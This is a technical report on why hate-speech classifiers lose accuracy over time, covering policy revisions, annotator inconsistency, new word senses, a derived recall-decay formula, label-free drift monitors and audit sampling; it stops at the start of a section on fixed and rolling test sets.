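Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025. The earlier version prohibited generalisations about people's mental health based on protected characteristics such as sexual orientation, and gave "mentally ill" as an example. The new version, *Hateful Conduct*, allows allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation. The correct label for a post calling gay people mentally ill therefore changed from "violation" to "allowed", even though none of the words in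 the post changed meaning. A classifier trained on the 2024 labels will flag such posts, producing false alarms under the current rules.

*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists other bans that Meta dropped, including those on comparing people to filth and on statements that a group does not exist. A simple comparison of the old and new policies can mislead, though. Schneider also lists the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment, but The Independent noted that Meta had moved it to another part of the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that slurs remained prohibited, so most old labels on posts containing slurs should still be correct. According to The Independent, the public policy only summarizes the more detailed rules that Meta's moderators follow, so outsiders can't work out how many old labels the revision made wrong.

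Smaller revisions are frequent. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its earlier hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024, an average of one every three months. Eight date from 2020 and only one from 2023. Some of these revisions may have changed only the wording.

Communities that write their own rules revise them too. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) followed the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023. They measured volatility as the number of rules added or removed, divided by the total number of rules across all monthly observations. Volatility was 0.82 for rules on hate speech and 0.70 for rules on harassment. They also found 2,691 cases in which at least half of a community's mix of rules changed between consecutive observations.

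Researchers can't calculate a monthly rate of change from these figures because the archive holds only four or five copies of the average community's rules over the 12 years. A language model sorted the rules into categories and matched the majority of human coders only 67% of the time, so some apparent changes may be sorting errors. The measure also misses rules that moderators reworded without adding or removing anything. Researchers could compare moderators' decisions with the timelines in *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which cover 67,545 rules in 5,225 communities.

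Testing for a rule change involves having people relabel a sample of old posts under the current rules, retraining the classifier on the new labels and measuring the improvement on recent posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that relabelling old data is often impractical. Relabelling only the posts that the revision affects takes less work. In the system that *Case as Judge* (2026) describes, software searches for past cases by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and moderators then correct the labels that the new policy changes.

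### Changed annotators

Annotators' standards can shift even if the written rules stay the same, but people are also inconsistent over short periods. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to label 50 texts as offensive or not, and to label them again two weeks later. They repeated their first answer 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so ordinary posts would probably get more consistent labels.

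When labels are reversed within two weeks, most of the reversals must be due to inattention or uncertainty, because society's standards can hardly have changed in that time. A relabelling test therefore needs recent posts as a control. If current annotators change 12% of the labels on five-year-old posts and 9% of the labels on last month's posts, only the difference of 3 percentage points suggests that standards have changed. The direction of the changes also matters, because a team that has become stricter will mostly change "harmless" labels to "violation".

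There is very little evidence on how people judge the same text years later. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a large archive of more than 80,000 language-technology papers and found only 56 that reported repeated labelling by the same people, with at most a year between labellings. They suggest that movements such as #MeToo could shift a whole population's judgements over longer periods, but their own experiment was far too short to test this.

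To separate the effects of changes in annotators from those of changes in rules, an operator can have the current team relabel old posts, using the old rulebook for a random half and the new one for the rest. Differences between the two halves come from the rules. Differences between the team's labels under the old rulebook and the original labels, beyond ordinary inconsistency, come from the annotators.

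### New senses of old words

To test for semantic change, the operator needs recent posts that use a word in its old sense and others that use it in its new sense. If "gammon" has become an insult, an old classifier should do worse on posts that use it as an insult than on recipes, and the difference should be smaller for a classifier trained on recent posts. The operator should also compare the old classifier's performance on these posts with its performance on other insults about the same political topic. Otherwise, the operator could attribute errors to the word's new sense when the classifier is actually unfamiliar with the topic.

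Di Bonaventura and colleagues explain why changes in word meaning are so hard to separate from other causes of decay. "Gammon" changed its meaning, moved into political discussion and became negative at the same time. They contrast "gammon" with terms for Asian people that became more offensive during the pandemic but mostly kept their meaning. Sorting posts by sense would not reveal that kind of change. Current annotators would have to judge old posts containing the terms, which would make the change difficult to distinguish from a general change in standards.

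Few studies isolate semantic change, and the main studies of decay do not measure how much of the loss it causes. Jin and colleagues tested the role of topics, and Justen and colleagues considered changes in the language and targets of abuse a more likely cause than changes in what moderators find abusive. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from McGillivray and colleagues, who sorted one classifier's errors by hand and found that at most 11% came from missing words whose meaning had changed. They did not measure how much these words contributed to the classifier's decay.

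The other evidence also suggests that changes in word meaning have a small effect over a few years. They can explain almost none of a loss that appears in 11 days, and if they had a large effect on the eight years of Chinese comments, something else must have nearly cancelled it out. They could matter more over longer periods. Röttger and Pierrehumbert note that, over decades, cultural shifts and slow changes in language add to the effects of news events.

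### The tests in order

Suppose a classifier's F1 has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65. Its recall has dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, its false-positive rate is still 0.05, and prevalence has fallen from 20% to 10%. The results of steps 2 and 3 below are invented to show how the operator would divide the loss.

1. **Fix prevalence.** At the old prevalence of 20%, the formula gives a current F1 of 0.74. Prevalence therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 loss. All later scores should use the same prevalence.
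2. **Relabel old posts under the current rules.** The operator retrains the classifier on the same old posts with corrected labels. If F1 on recent posts rises to 0.76, changed rules and annotators account for 0.02.
3. **Replace names, then new words.** The operator puts familiar equivalents into the recent posts and runs the retrained classifier again. If F1 rises to 0.79, unfamiliar names and words account for 0.03.
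4. **Test old and new senses of chosen words.** The remaining 0.01 is the most that semantic change could explain in this example, unless an earlier step has absorbed some of it. Relabelling, for instance, will also correct old posts whose words have since become offensive.

The order of the tests affects the share of decay attributed to each cause, because one post can contain both a new name and an insult that the rules no longer prohibit. Adjusting for prevalence comes first because it needs no labels beyond those in the audit sample. Testing for changes in word meaning comes last because it takes the most human judgement and is the easiest test to confuse with the others.

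A remainder of 0.01 is also too small to interpret as a difference in overall scores, because AlBERTo's scores varied by more than that when it was trained on the same data. The fourth test therefore has to compare errors on posts containing the chosen words, and the operator needs enough posts that use each word in each of its senses. Franzese and colleagues' lexicon of hateful terms, which records the terms' senses over more than a century, could supply the definitions annotators need to sort the posts by sense.

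## Estimating decay from the rate of word change

An operator can also use the rate at which offensive words change to estimate how much recall a classifier should lose. The estimate is rough, but the operator can make it before anyone has labelled new posts. Comparing it with the measured loss also suggests how much of that loss word change could explain.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a classifier has recall R0 when its training data ends, and a share w of violations depend on a particular word or sense. A post calling someone a "gammon" may depend on that word, while a threat to burn down someone's house doesn't depend on any single word. If people replace the same fraction of these words every year, a share e^(−λt) of the original words is still in use after t years. The yearly turnover rate, λ, is ln 2 divided by the half-life, the number of years people take to replace half the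 words.

A classifier may still catch an insult that was not in its training data, because the rest of the post looks abusive. The variable g is the share of recall that context preserves in this way.

| Violations | Share of all violations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hinge on a word | 1 − w | R0 |
| Hinge on a word the classifier knows | w × e^(−λt) | R0 |
| Hinge on a newer word or sense | w × (1 − e^(−λt)) | g × R0 |

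Multiplying each share by its recall and adding the results gives

R(t) = R0 × [1 − w(1 − g)(1 − e^(−λt))].

The loss can never exceed R0 × w × (1 − g), which is what it comes to once people have replaced every word. The derivation needs these assumptions:

- At the start, the classifier knows every word that matters, and its recall is the same whether or not a violation hinges on a word.
- Every word has the same chance of being replaced each year, however old or popular it is.
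- New words are as common in violations as the ones they replace, so w is constant.
- Context helps equally with every new word, so g is constant.
- Topics, rules and annotators' standards do not change.

The assumption of a constant rate comes from the linguist Morris Swadesh, who borrowed it from carbon-14 dating in the 1950s to estimate when related languages separated. *Evolution of the lexicon* (Serva, 2025) gives Swadesh's rate for words for basic concepts as 1.4 replacements per 10,000 words a year, a half-life of about 5,000 years. Serva also explains why the rate isn't constant, and there is no reason to expect the rate for insults to be steadier. Vocabulary changed quickly when new populations entered former Roman territory, for example, and more slowly once countries had standardised their national languages.

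### Worked cases

With the illustrative, unmeasured values R0 = 0.85, w = 0.3 and g = 0.5, recall can fall by at most 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12.75 percentage points. With a half-life of 30 years, people replace 2.3% of the words in the first year and recall falls by about 0.3 points. With a half-life of one year, they replace half the words and recall falls by about 6.4 points.

The next table uses the same inputs with the speeds found earlier for each kind of change.

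| Kind of change | Half-life used | Loss after 1 year (points) | Loss after 5 years (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Euphemisms for death and sex | 200 years or more | 0.04 or less | 0.2 or less |
| Pejoration of ordinary words | 100 years or more | 0.09 or less | 0.4 or less |
| Known offensive words that most people come to reject | About 50 years | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Official names for stigmatised groups | 15 to 60 years | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
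| Student slang | 4.5 years | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| New insulting senses online | 1 year | 6.4 | 12.4 |

Most of these half-lives are probably too short. The figures for official names come from terms chosen because they changed. The one-year figure is the time a new sense took to appear in tweets, and nobody has shown that people replace half of all online insults in a year. The 50-year figure comes from two words out of 13, so the data are compatible with a half-life of anywhere from about 14 to 400 years.

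Changes in ordinary vocabulary give an estimate of how slow decay could be. Solovyev, Bochkarev and Shevlyakova (2017), in *Dynamics of core of language vocabulary*, found that 13–15% of the most common English words leave that group every 50 years, which implies a half-life of 210 to 250 years. *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages* (2012) reports that about 30 of roughly 7,900 core words are replaced each year, which also implies a time scale of centuries. Words that leave the core usually remain in the language, so a classifier would go out of date even more slowly than these rates suggest.

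Counting the words that have become insults would be a better way to estimate λ, but the best recent list can't be used to calculate a yearly rate. Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from lists of abusive words and kept 19 that had both a harmless and a derogatory sense. Dividing 19 by 21,263 wouldn't give a yearly rate, because the starting lists contained only abusive words and the filters removed very common ones. The historical texts end in 1964 and the modern ones begin in 2001, so the dates of many changes are unknown.

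Real vocabularies contain both fast-changing and slow-changing words, so their decay doesn't follow a single average rate. Suppose 30% of the words that matter have a half-life of one year and the rest have a half-life of 100 years. Recall falls by 2.0 points in the first year, then by another 2.0 points over the next four. Extrapolating from the first year would predict a loss of 10 points after five years instead of 4.

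### Which input matters most

This table varies one input at a time, starting from w = 0.3, g = 0.5 and a half-life of 4.5 years.

| Input | Range | First-year loss (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| w | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| g | 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Half-life | 100 years to 1 year | 0.09 to 6.4 |

The half-life matters most at first, because it is the least certain input and changes the result about 70-fold. After several half-lives it hardly matters, and the loss depends mainly on w and g.

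Published data give only a loose idea of w. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured the share of abusive posts that contained at least one word from a list of abusive words. The share ranged from 33% in a collection of Facebook posts to 77% in one of Wikipedia comments. It was highest in the three collections closest to a random sample, so a w of 0.3 may be too low for a live service. *Latent Hatred* (2021) reports profanity rates of about 20% or more in the hateful posts of all but one of the public collections it covers.

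However, a post can contain an abusive word that isn't what makes it abusive, or be abusive because of a word that no list includes. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compares two collections of abuse from the pandemic and classes 85% of the abuse in one as explicit, but only 8% in the other. One of its examples of implicit abuse is a post that insists on the name "wuhanvirus", a new word that makes the post abusive.

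An operator can measure both inputs from an archive:

1. Draw a sample of violations from the end of the training period that the classifier did not train on.
2. Ask annotators to mark the word, if any, without which each post would be allowed. The share of posts with a mark is w.
3. Replace each marked word with a neutral placeholder and run the classifier on both versions. Its recall on the altered posts divided by its recall on the originals is g.

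With 400 violations and w = 0.3, only 120 posts would be available for estimating g, so the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The operator may not need to estimate g separately, though, because the formula uses only the product w(1 − g), which is the proportional fall in recall over the whole sample. If replacing the marked words lowers recall from 0.85 to 0.72, the product is about 0.15.

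People should choose which words to replace, because the words a classifier relies on may not be insults. In the Waseem tweets, Wiegand and colleagues found that "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Removing 25 such topic words lowered a classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Replacing topic words in the test above would measure how much the classifier depends on topics.

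A placeholder is a fair substitute for a newly coined word, but less so for an old word with a new sense. The classifier may have learned that "gammon" is harmless, which could make it do worse than if it had never seen the word. For such words, the operator should estimate g from real posts that use the new sense.

There is little published evidence on g. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues put recently coined words into sentences, Perspective changed its classification of 2.9% of the sentences, GPT-4o changed 9.4%, and the most sensitive model changed 16%. This suggests that one unfamiliar word often makes no difference. But some of the sentences were harmless, and the researchers did not specifically choose words that made a sentence offensive, so g could be much lower for the violations that matter here.

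### False alarms when a word loses its offensive sense

The same reasoning works for harmless posts. Let F0 be the initial false-positive rate, μ the yearly rate at which flagged words lose their offensive sense, and v the share of harmless posts that will contain such words once they all have. If the old classifier flags a share q of those posts, then

F(t) = F0 + v(q − F0)(1 − e^(−μt)).

An experiment by Wiegand and colleagues suggests that q can be high. A classifier trained on the Waseem tweets labeled 70% of a random sample of 500 tweets containing "football" or "sport" as abusive, although at most 5% were. These words had never been offensive, but the classifier had learned to associate them with abuse.

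The invented service from the first section has 99,300 harmless posts and 600 false alarms a day. If q is 0.7 and v is 0.1%, then after a year a half-life of 30 years adds fewer than two false alarms a day, and a half-life of one year adds 34. A half-life of 4 to 20 years, the range at which some shunned words have returned to ordinary use, adds 2 to 11 a day.

The result is very sensitive to v, because harmless posts greatly outnumber violations. If v is 1% and the half-life is one year, the classifier makes 345 more false alarms a day and its precision drops from 40% to 30%. An operator can start to estimate v with the scheme in *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), which sorts posts by whether they contain a slur or profanity and whether they are abusive, offensive or normal. The operator would then count the normal posts that contain such a word. Retraining would remove only some of the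 additional false alarms involving reclaimed slurs.

### Comparison with measured losses

In the German newspaper test, the gap in recall between the model trained on older data and the comparison model widened by 2.9 points from November 2019 to June 2020. Over those seven months, the formula gives a loss of 0.2 points with a half-life of 30 years, 1.1 points with slang's half-life of 4.5 years, and 4.2 points with a half-life of one year.

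These figures average accepted and rejected comments. If the change came entirely from rejected comments, their gap widened by twice as much, or 5.8 points. With the illustrative inputs, that would require a half-life of eight months. Slow historical change can't cause a loss that large, and rapid slang turnover could cause only part of it.

The new words in the comments suggest a better explanation. Justen and colleagues list the 20 most frequent new words for each two-month period. In March and April 2020 these were mostly pandemic terms, such as the German words for "virologist" and "compulsory masks", and none was an obvious insult. One insult, "Nazisau" (Nazi swine), appeared 51 times in January and February, while the name "Kemmerich" appeared 227 times.

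Some recall losses are too large for the formula to explain, however fast words change. On the Waseem tweets, Jin and colleagues found that recall for abuse was 43.8 points lower with a time-ordered split than with a random one. Wiegand and colleagues found a listed abusive word in 44.4% of the abusive tweets in that collection. Even if people had replaced every one of those words and context had not helped the classifier (w = 0.444 and g = 0), recall would have fallen by only 37 points. The word list is incomplete, but these assumptions are so extreme that something other than new insults must have contributed. The names of cooking-show contestants are the obvious candidate.

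Other losses are faster than the formula predicts. In the Founta tweets, which cover ten days, recall for abuse was 6.4 points lower with the time-ordered split. With a one-year half-life, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.2 points in ten days and takes a year to reach 6.4. It also doesn't fit the Chinese comments, where recall rose, because it only allows recall to fall.

A policy change can lower recall immediately. If a revised policy adds a category that makes up a tenth of all violations, and the old classifier flags none of it, recall drops from 0.85 to 0.765. This drop is larger than the one that two decades of change in official names would cause. Lower prevalence mainly affects precision and F1.

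### Published estimates of how fast text goes out of date

No published model predicts a harm classifier's lifetime from the turnover of offensive words. The closest work is by Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021). In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, they measured how quickly Reddit posts lose value as training data. They trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of old text, tested how well it predicted words in newer text, and worked out how much newer text would have trained an equally good model. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text had lost half its value.

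An exponential curve fitted the decline best. The half-life was 8.2 years for Reddit as a whole, 3.0 for world news, 4.6 for politics and 67 for relationships. These figures suggest that a politics forum will need new data much sooner than a relationship advice forum. They can't replace the half-life in the recall formula, however, because they reflect changes in topics as well as words, and because losing half the value of the training data doesn't usually halve a model's recall.

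Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, directly estimated how much performance models lose per year. For each test period, they trained models on data from different years and fitted a straight line to the change in score. The average loss per year was 7.7 points of F1 for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, 1.0 for classifying names in tweets and 0.3 for predicting the rating in a review. None of their eight tasks was harm detection. The highest figure may partly reflect a change in the mix of labels, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

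*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) also found that performance fell roughly linearly from year to year. The recall formula gives a nearly linear loss when the elapsed time is short compared with the half-life, but with a one-year half-life, the loss would shrink from 6.4 points in the first year to 3.2 in the second. Steady yearly losses therefore fit slow word turnover better, at least for the tasks in that paper. Its monthly results also had seasonal patterns, which the formula leaves out.

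Alkhalifa and colleagues tried to predict classifier performance from unlabelled text. Their *familiarity score* is the number of distinct words that the training and test texts share, divided by the number that appear only in the test text. Its correlation with performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 in their three data sets, so the score accounted for about a quarter to a third of the variation in performance. The score may help an operator choose which classifier to check first, but the correlation is too weak to set a date for retiring one.

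### Where the formula fails

Turnover is not constant when sudden events occur. Valavi and colleagues found that political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value as training data in 2015, as the next US presidential election approached. A smooth curve would have overestimated the loss before 2015 and underestimated it during that year.

Chance also makes the losses uneven. Serva shows that Swadesh's method can misdate languages badly even if the replacement rate is constant, because it uses at most 207 concepts. Offensive vocabularies have the same problem. If 100 equally common insults had a half-life of 4.5 years, people would replace about 14 of them in an average year, but anything from 7 to 21 would be unsurprising. The first-year loss could then be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.7 points. A few insults are usually much more common than the rest, which makes the range wider.

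The formula also treats replaced words as gone for good. Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022) found in *Slangvolution* that slang words change less in meaning than standard words do, but more in frequency. If an insult fades and returns with the same meaning, the classifier can still recognize it. Old senses can also remain relevant. In *Tracing Semantic Variation in Slang* (2022), computer models of how slang varies in meaning made better predictions when they could use senses more than a century old. Counting every word that falls out of fashion would therefore overestimate decay.

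People may also change the words they use because moderators act on those words. The rate of change then depends on the classifier itself, so past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

Finally, an average can hide rapid change in one community. Suppose 5% of violations come from a group whose insults have a half-life of one year, while the half-life elsewhere is 30 years. With the illustrative inputs, overall recall falls by 0.6 points in the first year, but recall on that group's violations falls by 6.4 points.

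## Detecting that a deployed classifier has gone stale

The operator of a deployed classifier has plenty of new posts but hardly any correct labels for them. Software can compute label-free monitors for every post, but these detect changes in the text or the scores, which are not the same as a loss of accuracy. People have to label some recent posts to find out whether the classifier misses more violations than it used to. The monitors are most useful for deciding which posts to check first.

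### Monitors that need no labels

The most direct monitor compares the text itself. Software counts how often each word, or each short run of letters, appears in an old batch of posts and in a new one. Write Pᵢ and Qᵢ for the share of item i in the old and new batches, and Mᵢ for the average of the two. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* is

D = √[½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ ÷ Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ ÷ Mᵢ)].

The distance between two batches is 0 when they have the same mix of items and 1 when they have none in common. A big change of subject increases it. Justen and colleagues used a similar measure, the correlation between ranked word lists, and found that blocks of German comments were less alike the further apart they were in time. The pandemic block's vocabulary was especially unusual. However, such measures give the same value whichever batch comes first, whereas the German classifiers lost much more performance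 on comments later than their training data than on earlier ones. The same distance can therefore accompany a large loss in performance or none.

A distance computed over all text is also insensitive to small changes. If a new insult makes up one word in 10,000, it raises D from 0 to about 0.007. For D to reach 0.30, about 17% of the new text would have to be items absent from the old text.

Operators can also monitor the classifier's mean score and the share of posts it flags. The share flagged is rπ + f(1 − π), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is prevalence, so it combines three quantities the operator would like to know separately. The invented service from the first section flags 1,000 of its 100,000 daily posts. If its recall fell from 57% to 47%, it would flag 930. It would also flag 930 if recall held steady and violations fell from 700 a day to about 580.

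Scores can also change because the software has changed. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimated the weekly share of toxic comments on three social networks in 2022 and noticed that Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores in May. Someone tracking only the mean score could have mistaken this for a drop in toxicity.

*Predictive entropy* measures how unsure the classifier is about a post. If p is the score, treated as a probability,

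H(x) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0.14 at a score of 0.02 or 0.98, so a rise in average entropy means that more posts fall in the uncertain middle. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes counting the posts in that middle region, and reports far fewer false alarms than with monitors that compare the input data directly. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may stay confident after the correct answers have changed. If an old classifier gives 0.02 to both a recipe for gammon and a post that uses "gammon" as an insult, the entropy is 0.14 for each, even though the second score is wrong.

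All four monitors depend only on the text and the classifier, so their readings don't change when people come to judge the same posts differently. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general rule that drift can be detected without labels only if p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrates this with data on 1.37 million loans. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, without altering the applications, left the readings of every label-free monitor exactly the same. This result was to be expected from the way the monitors work.

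When a word gains a new sense, the words around it usually change too, but a few hundred posts that use the new sense hardly affect an average over millions. Searching for individual words whose use has changed is a better way to find these cases.

Drift monitors can also raise false alarms. In Solozobov's loan data, the distance between old and new applications passed its threshold in every year after the first, even without artificial changes, and from 2012 all four monitors signalled drift every year. Such constant alarms don't help in deciding when to act. Solozobov also cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. A large platform can expect the same, because with millions of posts even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

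### DriftGuard

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested these monitors on toxic comments. They trained a small language model on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform whose archive includes human ratings of toxicity and of attacks on people's identity, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In a second experiment, they trained the model on comments from a Jigsaw collection and tested it on DynaHate, a collection that people wrote partly to fool hate speech classifiers. Their system signals drift if any of seven monitors passes its threshold. Asterisks mark the values that passed their thresholds.

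| Monitor | Threshold | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate | Needs human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Text distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 | No |
| Change in mean entropy | 0.03 | 0.0065 | 0.2188* | No |
| Change in mean score | 0.03 | −0.0007 | 0.1409* | No |
| Change in share flagged | – | −0.0011 | 0.1653* | No |
| Change in share of identity attacks | 0.005 | 0.0325* | – | Yes |
| Change in mean identity-attack rating | 0.01 | 0.0313* | – | Yes |
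| Change in missed violations, as a share of all posts | 0.005 | 0.0123* | 0.1311* | Yes |

On the later Civil Comments data, none of the four label-free monitors triggered, and the three monitors that triggered all relied on human annotation. Xin and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor specific harms as well as overall change in the text. That seems right, but an operator without fresh labels could not have used the monitors that triggered. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes for live use, such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models and lists of high-risk words, but did not test them.

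The outcome also depends heavily on the thresholds. Even switching to an entirely different data set did not raise the text distance enough to reach its threshold. The threshold for missed violations was only 0.005, which an unchanged classifier would exceed by chance about one time in eight, even if the reference batch also had 6,500 comments. The drop in recall on Civil Comments was also small, from about 0.87 to 0.845 if toxic comments made up half of both batches.

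Xin and colleagues then updated the model with 800 recent comments. For this targeted update, they aimed for 280 toxic comments the model was likely to miss, 200 more that attacked people's identity, 200 harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 120 it was unsure about. For comparison, they also updated it with 800 random comments, half of them toxic. Recall on Civil Comments rose from 0.8453 to 0.8777 with the targeted update and to 0.8501 with the random one.

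Part of the results table must be wrong. Missed violations as a share of all posts must equal (1 − recall) × prevalence, and each test set has only one prevalence. The rows without an update give a prevalence of 50% for Civil Comments and 55% for DynaHate, so the other rows should give the same figures.

| Test set and update | Recall | Missed share, as reported | Missed share, from recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
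| Civil Comments, none | 0.8453 | 0.0773 | 0.0773 |
| Civil Comments, random | 0.8501 | 0.0499 | 0.0749 |
| Civil Comments, targeted | 0.8777 | 0.0611 | 0.0611 |
| DynaHate, none | 0.7107 | 0.1594 | 0.1594 |
| DynaHate, random | 0.8171 | 0.0787 | 0.1008 |
| DynaHate, targeted | 0.8523 | 0.0813 | 0.0814 |

In the random-update rows, the recall and the share of violations missed contradict each other, and the error affects the main comparison. The targeted update missed fewer violations if the reported recall is correct, but the random update did better if the reported missed share is correct, with a recall of about 0.90 on Civil Comments and 0.86 on DynaHate. On Civil Comments, the random update's accuracy and macro F1 are consistent with the reported recall, so the targeted update was probably better there. On DynaHate, they don't show which figure is correct.

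The recall gains may also come partly from new decision thresholds. Xin and colleagues chose a new threshold after each update, aiming for a recall of at least 0.85, but kept the old model's threshold unchanged. Lowering a threshold raises recall without any retraining. On DynaHate, a lower threshold may explain much of the gain, since the reported accuracy implies that the share of harmless posts flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, and macro F1 hardly changed. On Civil Comments that share stayed at about 21%, so the model itself seems to have improved.

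The update also needed more than 800 labels, because picking out toxic comments that the model scores low requires knowing which comments are toxic. For DynaHate, Xin and colleagues used 3,000 labelled examples, half of them to choose the threshold. On a live service where 0.7% of posts are violations, finding the 480 toxic comments for the update would require labelling far more than 3,000 posts.

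### How large an audit sample must be

Precision is easy to monitor, because the operator can estimate it to within about 5 percentage points by labelling 400 random flagged posts. Recall is much harder, because the operator has to find the violations that the classifier missed.

Suppose the operator wants to notice if recall falls from r₀ to r₁. The number of violations needed in each of the two periods is about

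n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁)] ÷ (r₀ − r₁)².

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. For a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, n is about 250 violations per period. Moderators rejected 6.6% of the German newspaper comments, and at that prevalence a random sample would need about 3,800 posts per period to include 250 violations.

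| Fall in recall | Violations per period | Random posts at 6.6% prevalence | Random posts at 0.7% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 900 | 13,700 | 129,000 |
| 0.85 to 0.75 | 250 | 3,800 | 36,000 |
| 0.85 to 0.65 | 70 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gaps reported earlier between old and newer classifiers were 10 points or less, so a service with few violations may be unable to detect typical decay from one month's random sample. It can combine several months of samples or accept that it will detect only large falls. It can also run one very large audit at the start to measure the original recall almost exactly. About 115 violations per later period are then enough to detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

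### Sampling by score

Random sampling wastes effort on posts that are obviously harmless. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) discusses alternatives for rare classes. The simplest is *stratified sampling*, in which the operator sorts posts into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the number of posts in the band. Adding up the results gives an estimate of all violations, and dividing the number of flagged violations by that total gives recall.

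*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for reporting recall under the European Union's platform law. A poor classifier makes the bands less useful but does not bias the estimated counts, because people assign the labels. Wu and Resnick sampled roughly by *Neyman allocation*, which takes more posts from a band if it is large or its posts are hard to predict.

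This invented example has 100,000 posts, a prevalence of 6.6% and a recall of 0.85.

| Score band | Posts | Violations | Labels, smaller plan | Labels, safer plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 5,610 | 150 | 150 |
| Middle | 12,000 | 890 | 700 | 700 |
| Low | 80,000 | 100 | 650 | 1,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,600 | 1,500 | 2,250 |

The smaller plan estimates recall about as precisely as labeling 3,800 random posts would, with 60% fewer labels. It works well as long as most missed violations have middling scores. But semantic change is likely to put missed violations in the low band, because the classifier has learned to treat a word like "gammon" as harmless.

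Suppose recall falls to 0.75 because the classifier now gives low scores to 660 violations that it would once have flagged. An operator who had skipped the low band to save money would see measured recall fall only from 0.86 to 0.85 and would conclude that the classifier was still working well. The smaller plan would detect the fall only about 60% of the time, because those 660 violations are spread among some 80,000 posts. Labelling 1,400 posts in the low band brings the chance of detection back to about 80% and still requires 40% fewer labels in total than a random sample.

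Labelling mistakes matter most in the low band. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of its posts as violations, the estimate gains 800 violations that don't exist, and recall appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.85. This would look just like the decay the operator is trying to detect. A second annotator should therefore check every low-band post that the first marks as a violation. There will usually be few of these posts.

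High-scoring posts make up a much larger share of the sample than of all posts on the service. Wu and Resnick warn against calculating how scores are distributed among violations directly from such a sample. The operator has to weight each labelled post by the number of posts it represents.

### Late labels, user reports and appeals

*STUDD* (2021) notes that labels can arrive late, for only some cases, or not at all. Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a loan has gone bad, according to Solozobov. Moderators can label a post within minutes, so most of the delay on a social network comes from queues and appeals. An operator should file each label under the date of the post and compare months only after moderators have had the same amount of time to label each one. Otherwise the latest month will seem to have few violations because moderators have not finished reviewing its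 posts.

Deploying a classifier can remove the labels needed to check it. At the German newspaper, moderators read every comment before publication, so each one had a label. If a newspaper uses a classifier to publish low-scoring comments automatically, moderators see only the rest, and the newspaper can no longer tell from their decisions how many violations got through. Having people read a small random sample of the low-scoring comments would solve this.

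Users report some of the posts that the classifier did not flag, but which posts get reported depends on who sees them and how those people feel about them. Popular posts get more reports than obscure ones. A hateful remark in a group whose members all agree with it may get none, and an organised campaign can get a harmless post reported hundreds of times. A new insult may also go unreported until people outside the group that coined it learn what it means. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of recall. Reports are still useful leads, particularly if several independent users complain about unflagged posts containing the same word.

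Appeals reveal only false alarms, and only those that people contest. If users appeal against 5% of removals and win half the time, at least 2.5% of removals were mistakes, but the true figure could be as high as 97.5% because nobody has reviewed the other 95%. The success rate can rise because the classifier has got worse, because the rules have changed, or because the platform has made its appeal form easier to find. Successful appeals over posts that share a word are still good evidence that the classifier is mishandling that word, and they may be the first sign that people are reclaiming a slur.

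### Fixed and rolling test sets

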